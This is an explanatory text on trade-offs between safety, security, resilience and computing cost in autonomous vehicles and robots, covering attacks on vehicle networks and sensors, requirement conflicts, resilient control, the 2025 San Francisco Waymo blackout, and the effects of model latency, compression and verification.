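Engineers can miss conflicts between safety and security if they design security measures separately. Nigam and colleagues criticise security engineers who don't consider the safety argument and so propose mechanisms with unreasonable delays. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020), a guide to the cybersecurity standard for cars, suggests writing security arguments in a logical language. A program could then check whether a new countermeasure breaks a safety assumption, such as a limit on communication delay.

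Attackers can cause delays too. In an example that Dantas and colleagues take from the standard, a car's control unit sends requests to the headlamp over a cable shared with other components. An attacker who floods the cable with high-priority messages can delay or block those requests. An authentication code would not prevent this, because the false messages occupy the cable before any receiver can reject them.

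### Stopping a machine on purpose

Engineers often design robots and driverless cars to stop when something seems seriously wrong. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco exploited this to immobilise driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't need access to the software, but attackers who have it can force a stop in other ways. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on autonomous vehicles, describes an attack on Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. The attacker altered sensor data as the car drove, causing emergency braking or collisions.

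An attack that stops a delivery robot need not break any safety guarantee, because a stationary robot stays in its safe set. But a stationary vehicle can be dangerous on a motorway or in front of an ambulance, so the designer should not count every stop as safe.

Requiring several sensors to agree before a robot stops makes it harder for an attacker to force a stop, but it also raises the chance of missing a real hazard. Suppose the robot has three sensors, and each independently fails to detect 1 per cent of the people in its path.

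| The robot stops if a person is detected by | Chance of missing a person | Sensors an attacker must fool to force a stop | Sensors an attacker must blind to prevent a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 3 |
| At least two sensors | 3 in 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| All three sensors | 3 in 100 | 3 | 1 |

Under the first rule, a fourth sensor would make accidental misses a hundred times rarer, but it would also give the attacker one more device to fool. The figures in the second column assume that sensors fail independently, so they don't apply if an attacker can blind all three at once.

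Airbags raise the same difficulty. To avoid firing one by mistake, engineers can use a voter, a component that compares independent signals, such as those from a crash sensor and a gyroscope. Nigam and colleagues consider an attack that triggers the voter and another that stops it from working. In their example, false triggering ranks as more serious in the safety assessment, so the security engineer adds a plausibility check that blocks doubtful commands. The safety engineer then has to show that the check won't block the airbag in a real crash. Nigam and colleagues suggest that whenever engineers add protection against an attack that triggers a function, they should check again for hazards in which the function fails to operate.

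### Checks that reject true readings

A plausibility check compares a reading with a model's prediction. Suppose the delivery robot's makers add one that discards any position reading more than 1 metre from the prediction. When the robot starts 4 metres short of the drop-off point, its carpet model predicts that the first push will end exactly there. On the tiles, the push ends 2 metres past that point, beyond the line in front of the glass door. The robot discards the true reading, relies on the prediction that it has arrived and stays where it is, whereas without the check it would have rolled back.

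An attacker could produce the same result by polishing the floor. If the engineer widens the tolerance to 2.5 metres, the robot accepts the true reading but also accepts false readings up to 2.5 metres out. A better model allows a tighter tolerance, so the robot rejects fewer true readings and accepts fewer false ones. If an attacker learns the tolerance and adapts, choosing the tolerance becomes a game between attacker and defender.

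*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports on an expert seminar held in April 2024. The participants warned that safety monitors may restrict a system too much, and they considered it an open problem how to decide between a monitor and a learned component when the two disagree. One remedy they discussed was plausibility checks based on models of motion, which would share the delivery robot's weakness if the model is wrong.

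### Remote access

A remote operator who can stop a runaway robot makes it safer, but an intruder who gains the operator's access can also stop or start the robot. Internal connections carry a similar risk. Curran and colleagues report that the Robot Operating System (ROS), the software autonomous vehicles most commonly use to pass messages between components, does not authenticate messages or new components. An attacker on the network can therefore add a component or replay old messages. Its successor, ROS2, has a security extension, but an attacker may be able to bypass its access rules using out-of-date permission files.

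Removing unnecessary access reduces this risk, often without reducing safety much. Curran and colleagues mention AVGuardian, a system that finds software modules with more permissions than they need and restricts them. For example, a module that only reads the camera does not need to command the brakes. The conflict remains for access that the safety design requires, such as the operator's stop command.

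### How often do requirements conflict?

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Contradictions Identification of Safety and Security Requirements for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a method for finding conflicts in long lists of requirements. They count two requirements as contradictory if

- both must hold at the same time, and
- they demand conflicting actions or states of the same object, or the same steps in a different order.

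Safety and security requirements can conflict over the order of steps. If hackers attack a chemical plant, a security requirement may be to disconnect the reactor from the internet before halting it, to protect information quickly, while a safety requirement may be to halt it first. Two safety requirements can also conflict. After the attack, staff may have to enter the damaged reactor to repair it under one requirement but keep away from it under another.

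Sun and colleagues tried the method on a simplified factory with two driverless vehicles and a control centre. If an obstacle slightly damages the first vehicle, it must accept data from the second so that the second can help. But if hackers have taken over the second vehicle, the first must refuse its data. These two requirements conflict only if the damage and the takeover happen together, which is possible if the hackers control the whole fleet. An analyst who considered one incident at a time would miss the conflict.

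This was the only contradiction they worked through among the 35 requirements they listed, and both of the conflicting requirements are labeled "safety". The list seems to contain at least one more contradiction by their own definition. If hackers control the second vehicle, the first must accept only critical data from it under one security requirement and refuse the data under another. The case study therefore demonstrates the method but does not measure how common conflicts are.

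Such a search also takes a lot of work. Thirty-five requirements make 595 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. Software can discard pairs that concern different objects, but analysts still have to judge whether two verbs conflict and, often, whether two conditions can occur together. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may miss some conflicts and that there are few documented real cases they could use to improve it.

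Broader reviews do not report how often safety and security conflict in real projects either, so the rate remains unknown. Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille (2020), in *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems*, classified 95 publications on engineering the two properties together. Requirements were the subject of 33, architecture and design of 28, and testing of only 3. The review counts methods and application areas, not conflicts. Sun and colleagues found that most research in their own field looks for ways in which safety and security reinforce each other, and that little work addresses contradictions.

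### One analysis or two?

Engineers often discover conflicts between safety and security measures late. Johnson and Kelly attribute this to safety and security teams that work separately, often in different places, and find out about a conflict when the design is already expensive to change. Engineers have developed several joint methods to find conflicts earlier.

STPA-Sec extends systems-theoretic process analysis, a safety method in which analysts examine the control loop, list the controller's commands and ask when it would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime each one. STPA-Sec also considers how an attacker could cause those situations. For the delivery robot, it is dangerous to withhold "stop" near a person or to give it in the doorway of a fire exit. An analyst who lists both cases can see that an attacker might exploit either. Johnson and Kelly cite a case study on a car in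 which STPA-Sec was most useful early in the design but was not sufficient on its own.

Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) starts from the individual parts, adding the ways an attacker could exploit each one to a table in which safety engineers list the ways it can fail. In the original table, engineers usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the failures. Frequency is hard to score for attacks. Nigam and colleagues note that the usual frequency score reflects how often faults occur, not how likely an attack is. A failure with scores of 9, 2 and 3 gets 54 points, but if an attacker can cause it at will, a frequency score of 10 would raise the total to 270.

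Johnson and Kelly argue against merging safety and security analysis completely. Methods that require everyone to meet take a lot of time, and there are often too few security specialists to attend every meeting. A single measure of risk discards information about uncertainty, and major security patches can arrive faster than analysts can repeat a joint analysis. In their framework, each team keeps its own methods and experts, and the teams exchange information about risks at agreed synchronisation points. In the airbag example, the security engineer would report the new plausibility check at such a point, and the safety engineer would examine whether it could block the airbag.

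A follow-up, *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020), applied the framework to a case study. It used requirements from the safety standard IEC 61508 and the security standard Common Criteria in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. It still called the framework a candidate solution.

The participants in the 2024 seminar agreed that current vehicle standards lack a clear method for including security risks in safety assessments, and that companies have therefore invented their own, inconsistent procedures. They called for a unified approach to safety and security from the design stage onwards. This could prevent some of the conflicts that separate teams find only when they compare results, but it would take up more of the time of security specialists, who are scarce.

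Under either arrangement, someone has to decide when safety and security engineers disagree. Johnson and Kelly doubt that an engineer from only one field would have the oversight or authority to judge effects on the other, and warn that such an engineer may be overconfident about risks outside their own field.

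## Why is a robust system not always a resilient one?

A system can be robust against every disturbance its designers allowed for and still fail completely under a worse one, whereas a resilient system would give up part of its task and continue with the rest. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and driverless taxis designed to request human guidance in uncertain situations blocked junctions across the city while they waited for replies.

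### Relaxing a requirement at a price

Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Control*, put the difference into mathematics. Let z be the plan, J(z) its cost and ξ the disturbance, and write the requirements as g(z, ξ) ≤ 0. A robust controller solves

minimise J(z) subject to Pr[ g(z, ξ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The plan may fail in a fraction δ of cases. If δ = 0, it must meet every requirement under every disturbance on the designer's list. If δ = 0.01, it may fail in 1 per cent of cases, and the problem sets no limit on how severe those failures can be.

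A resilient controller may relax each requirement by a slack s(ξ), which depends on the disturbance, but it pays a violation cost h(s):

minimise J(z) + E[ h(s(ξ)) ] subject to g(z, ξ) ≤ s(ξ) for every ξ.

It stops relaxing when a little more slack would reduce J by exactly as much as it would increase the expected violation cost.

Suppose the delivery robot has to set out each day with z units of spare battery charge, at a cost of z² for the extra weight and charging time. On 99 days in 100 it needs at least 1 unit. On the remaining day a lift breaks down, the robot has to take a long ramp, and it needs 10. If it falls s units short, it leaves parcels undelivered at a cost of 100·s². The resilient choice minimises

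z² + 0.01·100·(10 − z)² = z² + (10 − z)²,

which gives z = 5. There, carrying slightly less charge saves 10 per unit and adds 10 per unit to the expected violation cost.

| Design | Spare charge z | Daily cost of carrying it | Shortfall on the bad day | Expected violation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, δ = 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Robust, δ = 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 82 |
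| Resilient | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The resilient design costs half as much on average as the one that covers every day, and on the bad day it falls short by less than the design that ignores that day. But when the lift breaks down, the shortfall costs 2,500, which the fully robust robot would have avoided. The saving also depends on the estimate that the lift breaks down on 1 day in 100. If the rate is above 3 days in 100, the resilient choice of z = 5 costs more on average than z = 10.

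The penalty for a violation matters just as much. If the penalty for a shortfall were only s² instead of 100·s², the best z would be about 0.55, and the robot would run short on ordinary days too. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that their controller may break requirements under mild disturbances that it could have handled.

They also proved that robust control is a special case of their scheme, in which every violation incurs the same fixed penalty, however large the violation is. The robot would then carry 10 units if the penalty were above 9,900 and 1 unit if it were below, but never 5. A partial reserve would not help, because a small shortfall would incur the same penalty as a large one.

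### Requirements that allow no slack

An all-or-nothing rule is right for some requirements. An engineer may let the robot deliver parcels late, but may not let it pass closer to people than the safe distance, even in a crowded corridor. Merely keeping the expected cost low would still permit an occasional collision. Other limits are physical. A controller can plan to exceed a motor's rated thrust for a few seconds if the motor can deliver it, but it cannot draw charge from an empty battery.

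Chamon and colleagues therefore divide requirements into critical ones, which the controller treats robustly, and nominal ones, which it may relax. They formulated the combined problem but didn't solve it, because the fixed penalty makes it hard to optimise. The problem is easier if the critical requirements allow no slack, provided that some plan can meet them. The quadratic program for stability and safety has this form. It leaves the robot standing behind a pillar, which shows that meeting the critical requirement doesn't ensure a useful outcome.

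In simulations, Chamon and colleagues compared the two controllers on a small four-rotor aircraft that had to push a box of unknown weight out of its way. The robust plan, with δ = 0.1, reached the target when the box was light but failed with the two heavier ones. The resilient controller, which could exceed its thrust limit or stop short of the target, pushed the medium box hard enough to come close to the target. With the heavy box, it stopped before entering the room. In another test, gusts of wind blew the aircraft towards a wall. The resilient controller replanned at every step and exceeded the thrust limit to avoid the wall, even though it would then overshoot the permitted region on the other side.

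Resilience can also take more effort than robustness. In a surveillance task, a guard who could not see a whole field at once had to choose where to stand to watch the animals scattered over it. The robust guard, with δ = 0.2, moved just far enough from home to reach the required probability. The resilient guard moved farther, to the centre, so that no animal could stray far out of view.

All of these controllers still depend on a list of possible disturbances and how likely each one is. The robot with 5 units of charge is well prepared for a broken lift, but it isn't resilient by the broader standard of Bagchi and colleagues, which includes events that nobody designed for. Replanning during the run comes closer to that standard because the controller responds to the gust it has actually met. Chamon and colleagues leave the stability of the replanning version to future work.

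### Dividing effort between prevention and recovery

A designer also has to decide which events to prevent and which to recover from. Huang and colleagues, who argue that perfect security or perfect robustness would make a system useless, model this choice as a set of linked games. They write the motion of the system as

ẋ = f(t, x, u, w; θ),

where θ is the condition of the computers and network, for example healthy or compromised. In the first game, the controller chooses u to keep a cost low while the disturbance w acts as an opponent that tries to raise it, as in H-infinity design. In the second, a defender and an attacker choose actions that affect how θ changes. The games are linked because θ appears in the equation of motion. Once an intruder has made θ "compromised", the controller may be steering by old measurements.

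Security, resilience and robustness can substitute for one another. Suppose a fleet of robots is always either working normally or compromised. Intruders break in λ = 4 times a year, and the operator recovers at a rate of μ = 52 a year, or in one week on average. The fleet is then compromised for a share λ/(λ + μ) of the time, about 7 per cent. Halving the break-ins through better security lowers this to 3.7 per cent, as does halving the recovery time through better resilience. A more robust controller that halves the damage done on each compromised day reduces the total loss by nearly the same amount. The designer should pay for whichever improvement is cheapest, and since each kind usually gets more expensive as more of it is added, the best plan tends to include all three.

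An attacker who watches the defender changes the answer. Suppose the operator can spend its time on blocking known attacks or on practising recovery, and an attack puts the fleet out of service for this many days:

| Operator's effort | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| All on blocking known attacks | 0 | 8 |
| All on practising recovery | 4 | 2 |

If 90 per cent of attacks were of the known kind whatever the operator did, putting all the effort into blocking them would be best, and the fleet would lose an average of 0.8 days per attack. But an attacker who sees that the operator has prepared only for known attacks will use a new one, and the fleet will lose 8 days. If the days lost vary in proportion to how the effort is divided, the operator should put a fifth of it into blocking and the rest into recovery. The fleet then loses 3.2 days whichever kind of attack comes, and no other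 division has a lower worst case.

In practice, the table is hard to fill in. Huang and colleagues note that engineers have well-established measures of robustness, but measures of security depend on the particular attack and defence.

### Robust yet fragile

Concentrating on the expected threat is risky even without an attacker. Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued that highly optimised systems are "robust yet fragile". Tuning a system for the disturbances its designers expect makes it very good at handling those but leaves it exposed to others. In one of their models, sparks fall more often in some parts of a forest than in others. A forester who wants to save as much timber as possible on average puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. Most fires then stay small, but a spark in an area with few firebreaks can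 burn a huge area.

The same thing happens with a repair budget. Suppose the robots' owner has 11 units to spend against two kinds of breakdown, blocked corridors and power cuts, and believes blocked corridors are 100 times as common. Spending r units against one kind reduces the loss from each such breakdown to 1/r. If the owner is right, spending 10 units on corridors and 1 on power cuts gives the lowest average loss, 0.11 per breakdown, which is 40 per cent less than the 0.18 from an even split. If power cuts are in fact 100 times as common, the same spending gives an average loss of 0.99, more than five times the loss from an even split, which is 0.18 in both cases.

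Bode's integral gives an exact version of this trade-off for linear feedback loops. The general argument is looser. It assumes that designers use up a limited budget on the expected cases, so a larger budget can reduce both losses at once. It also doesn't show which unexpected event will do the damage, and engineers mostly have to learn that from tests and accidents.

### The San Francisco power cut

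On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published after the outage, said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributed the stoppages to a backlog of confirmation requests. The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

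It is sensible for an unsure car to ask a remote worker before proceeding, and this rule had worked in smaller outages, but it relies on somebody being free to answer. In a made-up example, remote workers can handle 40 requests a minute but receive 50. The backlog grows by 10 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes. The blackout made many cars unsure at the same time, so a precaution that made each car safer on its own became a bottleneck for the fleet. Stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car separately.

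At a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Later that month, Waymo (2026) disclosed figures in a written answer to the commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

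*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) focuses on how the stops affected other people. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency workers had moved its cars. The city had records of at least four, and believed its staff had not recorded others because they were busy with the emergency.

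Recovery was slow to begin. Waymo noticed an unusual number of requests at about 5 p.m. and suspended its service at 5:55. The city received the most reports after that, between 6 and 8 p.m. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive the locations of blocked streets that evening, and she did not confirm until 8:24 that the company had stopped taking passengers.

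In Chamon and colleagues' terms, Waymo could have relaxed either the requirement to carry passengers or the requirement to get confirmation before crossing a doubtful junction. Stopping the service earlier would have lost Waymo fares. Dropping the confirmation would have kept the cars moving but might have sent some of them across when it wasn't safe. A car stuck in a junction transported nobody and also endangered people waiting for an ambulance. Much of that harm fell on the city and its residents, so a company that based its violation costs on its own losses would set them too low.

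### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo has since made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which speeds up recovery without making any car less cautious. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This marking makes cars there somewhat less cautious, because they will more often cross without sending a request. If a car's camera has merely failed to see a working light, the car may treat the junction as a four-way stop while other drivers have a green signal.

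Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and how long cars stop. The city can't measure how quickly the fleet recovered without the durations. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quoted Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted regulators to require proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

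California's vehicle regulator adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out an existing state law. Under the rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and report when their cars become immobilised. During the outage, one dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first sent a message to avoid the area of a fire. The rules also let local officials close an area to driverless cars, after which a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. That limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car in a traffic jam may be unable to obey it.

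The next big disruption came on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars idling in gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Information about blackouts could not have kept these cars charged. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the mayor took the matter to the state. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, describes the view of the mayor's office in terms close to Carlson and Doyle's, saying that the taxis work well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones.

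Six weeks after the gridlock, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion to more of California. They had asked the company in May to explain how it protects riders during major disruptions, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the staff accepted the answer. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December outage. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the vehicle regulator is responsible for the safe operation of the cars on public roads.

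## What is given up for speed, energy and computing power?

A learned system has limited time, energy and computing power, and most improvements to its other properties use some of these. A backup processor, for example, helps the system tolerate faults but drains the battery. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes an electric vehicle with a 6 kilowatt-hour battery. Without its self-driving computer, the vehicle uses 0.6 kilowatts and can drive for 10 hours on one charge. The computer uses another 0.175 kilowatts, which reduces the driving time to 7.7 hours. Any safety check that needs extra computation reduces it further.

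### When a more accurate model makes a car less safe

A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 3 metres in 150 milliseconds. If a more accurate perception model takes 150 milliseconds longer over each image, the car starts braking 3 metres later. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·T + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, T the delay between the camera image and the brakes, and a the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with a = 8 m/s² and T = 150 milliseconds, the car needs 28 metres. If it recognises a parked lorry from 30 metres away, it stops 2 metres short. With T = 300 milliseconds it needs 31 metres, and hits the lorry at about 4 m/s.

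The slower model may recognise the lorry from farther away, though. If it gains Δs metres of detection distance and costs ΔT seconds, the car is safer when

Δs > v·ΔT.

A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 3 metres in 150 milliseconds, so a model that adds that much delay makes the vehicle safer if it detects a lorry more than 3 metres sooner. At 30 m/s the model has to detect it more than 4.5 metres sooner, so the same model could be safer in town but less safe on a motorway.

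Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, tested emergency braking in the CARLA simulator. A medium-sized detector on the car's own computer took 95 milliseconds per image. A larger one on a remote server took 51 milliseconds, including a typical network delay of 22. The remote detector recognised obstacles almost 20 metres sooner. A car at 60 miles per hour travels only 1.2 metres in the 44 milliseconds saved, so nearly all of the advantage came from the better model.

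Sharma and colleagues ruled out the larger detector because it would have taken 126 milliseconds on the car's own computer, and a new image arrived every 100 milliseconds. By the break-even rule, it might still have been safer than the medium detector. Even if skipping images had added another 100 milliseconds, the car would have lost about 3.5 metres and gained almost 20.

The remote detector's advantage depends on the network. When the delay reached 55 to 65 milliseconds, a fast truck braked too late. With still rarer delays, trucks braked too late even at 40 miles per hour.

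### How much delay can a driving system tolerate?

The stopping formula covers a car driving straight at a stationary object, but delay also affects steering, because the car corrects its course using old images. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a network that steers directly from camera images in CARLA. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91 per cent of its routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8 per cent and collided on at least 83 per cent. They also sent commands less often as they lengthened the delay, which may explain part of the poorer results.

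Another system degraded more gradually. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a driving score of 75.6 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with 500 and 11.3 with 1,000. Its design separates a slow model of the surroundings from a fast part that reads new images and picks an action in 110 milliseconds. The car doesn't wait for the slow model, which would take 942 milliseconds, so it acts on new images and a slightly outdated model of the wider scene.

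Engineers can also use the heavier computation only where it helps. Weng and Yun's network can switch between full resolution and three-quarters scale, which has 56 per cent as many pixels. The lower resolution hardly affected lane keeping, but the car ran more red lights because traffic lights are small in the image. When the network switched to full resolution within 5 metres of a traffic light, red-light violations fell from 42 to 15 in one setting and from 43 to 17 in another. The simulator supplied the positions of the lights, so a real car would need a map.

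*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) applies the same idea to planning. Its planner revises a proposed trajectory only if a classifier predicts a collision. Planning takes 0.36 seconds per trajectory if the planner never revises, 1.16 if it always does, and 0.43 at the classifier threshold that gave the best driving. However, if the classifier misses a collision, the planner does not revise the trajectory.

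Some delay comes from poor timing. Suppose images arrive every 100 milliseconds and a detector takes 190 milliseconds to process each one. When it finishes the first image, the newest one is already 90 milliseconds old. If it starts on that image at once, the result will be 280 milliseconds old when it finishes. If it waits 10 milliseconds for the next image, the result will be only 190 milliseconds old. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020) noted that waiting can reduce latency in this way. It also proposed scoring a detector against the state of the world when its answer arrives, so that a single score reflects both delay and accuracy.

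### Fewer messages, weaker guarantees

A controller that sends commands by radio uses energy and network capacity for each one, and the receiver may also have to authenticate it. In event-triggered control, the system keeps following its last command until its state has changed too much. If x_k is the state on which that command relied and x the current state, the error is e = x_k − x, and the controller sends a new command when

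|e| ≥ σ·|x|.

Suppose the delivery robot moves at exactly the speed ordered, and the controller orders a speed of −x_k, so that the robot slows down as it approaches the drop-off point at 0. Then ẋ = −x_k = −x − e. The squared distance x² changes at the rate −2x² − 2xe, which is at most −2(1 − σ)x² because |e| never exceeds σ|x|. It follows that

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−(1−σ)t)·|x(0)|

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. This is exponential convergence, as defined in *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022), at the rate 1 − σ.

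| σ | Commands per second | Guaranteed time to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.4 s |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.9 s |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 saves eight commands a second and lengthens the guaranteed time by 0.6 seconds. Raising it further to 0.9 saves less than one more command a second but makes the guaranteed time five times as long.

On an undisturbed run, the robot halves its distance to the target in under 0.7 seconds at all three settings. It moves slightly too fast because its last command was set when it was farther away. The guarantee must also cover the opposite error. If somebody pushes the robot away from its target, the old command is too weak, and with σ = 0.9 it can be as little as a tenth of what the new position requires.

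Near the target, the threshold σ|x| is close to zero, so sensor noise can trigger a stream of commands. Designers can require a fixed minimum error to trigger a command, but they can then guarantee only that the robot ends up close to its target.

Learned controllers complicate the choice because sending fewer messages can also mean fewer chances to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2025), the controller updates its network weights only at events, and the method guarantees that all signals stay bounded. *Neural Event-Triggered Control with Optimal Scheduling* (2025) trains the controller to need as few updates as possible, which can save messages that adjusting σ alone would not.

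### Smaller networks

Engineers compress a trained network mainly by pruning, which removes weights or larger blocks, and by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. *RLRC* and *SPAR* measured the effects of compression on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements.

*RLRC* (2025) compressed OpenVLA, a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Using 8-bit precision nearly halved its memory and lowered its success rate on one set of tasks only from 84.7 to 84.6 per cent, but each decision took 283 milliseconds instead of 169. Using 4-bit precision cut the time to 134 milliseconds and lowered the success rate to 81.0 per cent. Removing individual weights scattered through the model did little harm but saved almost no time, because ordinary hardware still processes the zeros left in their place.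 Removing whole blocks saved about 30 milliseconds, but the success rate fell to 23.4 per cent with one method and 0.2 per cent with another. Retraining raised these rates to 84.0 and 82.6 per cent.

The damage from lower precision can depend on how engineers distribute the bits across a model. *QVLA* (2026) found that using the same low precision throughout significantly reduced performance. With precision set separately for each channel, the compressed model could outperform the original.

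In *SPAR*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) also tested robustness. They pruned π0.5, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, then retrained it, partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. They tested it on tasks with changes to the camera angle, lighting, wording of the instruction, starting position of the robot and other conditions.

| Parameters (billions) | Time per decision (ms) | Success on standard tasks (%) | Success on perturbed tasks (%) |
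|---|---|---|---|
| 3.37 (unpruned) | 295 | 97.7 | 84.5 |
| 1.78 | 166 | 97.8 | 78.2 |
| 1.61 | 163 | 97.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.12 | 149 | 93.5 | 56.8 |

An engineer who tested only the standard tasks would conclude that removing almost half of the model did no harm. Under perturbation, the model with 1.78 billion parameters handled changed lighting as well as before, but its success rate from unfamiliar starting positions fell from 77.9 to 62.0 per cent. Pruning further, to 1.12 billion, saved only another 17 milliseconds and lowered success on the perturbed tasks by 21 points.

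Some of this loss may come from the training method. Reinforcement learning raised the pruned models' scores on perturbed tasks by 5.5 to 9.4 points, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that training under more varied conditions could recover more of the loss.

A gentler form of pruning, which did not change the width of the model's internal representation, reduced success on standard tasks by at most 0.35 points. Zheng and colleagues did not report how robust the models pruned this way were to perturbations. On a real two-armed robot, one such model succeeded in 76 of 120 trials, compared with 85 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

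Average scores can also hide the loss of rare cases. If a wet-floor sign appears in one task in 300, a model that fails every such task loses only a third of a percentage point. Weng and Yun's car shows the same problem when its input resolution is lowered to reduce computation. With no added delay, it still completed every route but ran more red lights.

### Why larger networks are harder to verify

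Formal proofs also get harder as networks get larger. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A network with n such units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and behaves as a different linear function in each. Twenty units can have about a million combinations, and 60 can have so many that a program checking a million per second would need over 36,000 years to check them all.

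Verifiers avoid most of this work when the range of inputs is narrow, because many units then stay either active or inactive across the whole range. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Their tool often needed hours to prove a single property of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools can verify much larger networks, but mostly for small changes to one image at a time. The size limit thus depends on the property and the range of inputs as well as the number of units. A model like π0.5 is still far too large to verify, even after pruning.

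A faster method computes only the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose two units always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method computes a range of −1 to 1. Such overestimates can grow from layer to layer until the method can no longer confirm a property that holds. In a closed loop, they can also grow from one time step to the next.

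Engineers can reduce the computation needed for verification by using a smaller controller, which may perform worse, or by proving only that a small safety filter works, which leaves the perception network unverified. A proof for the original network does not automatically apply to a compressed version, because rounding the weights changes the function that the network computes. Engineers have to verify the compressed version separately or include the rounding error in the original proof.

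### Protecting modules according to their weaknesses

Radiation or heat can flip a bit in a processor, which may change a result without warning. Wan and colleagues injected such faults into Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured how often the faults changed its final output.

The perception and localisation modules were slow but tolerated faults well, because they process large amounts of overlapping data and can often filter out a wrong value. One camera detector took 42 milliseconds. Three control modules each took less than 0.1 milliseconds, but faults in them reached the final output in 20, 71 and 80 per cent of cases.

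Their scheme, Vulnerability-Adaptive Protection (VAP), therefore uses a cheap software check for perception and localisation. The check looks for results that differ suddenly from recent ones. For planning and control, VAP runs the software on duplicate hardware and saves messages so that a faulty module can repeat its work. Wan and colleagues compared it with four schemes that treat every module alike:

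| Protection | Delay (ms) | Extra computing energy (%) | Driving time (hours) | Faults reaching the output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 0 | 7.7 | 46.5 |
| Software check everywhere | 245 | 33 | 7.2 | 24.2 |
| Running everything twice | 347 | 75 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Three computers that vote | 164 | 170 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Saving and restoring the full state | 610 | 92 | 6.4 | 0 |
| VAP | 173 | 4 | 7.7 | 0 |

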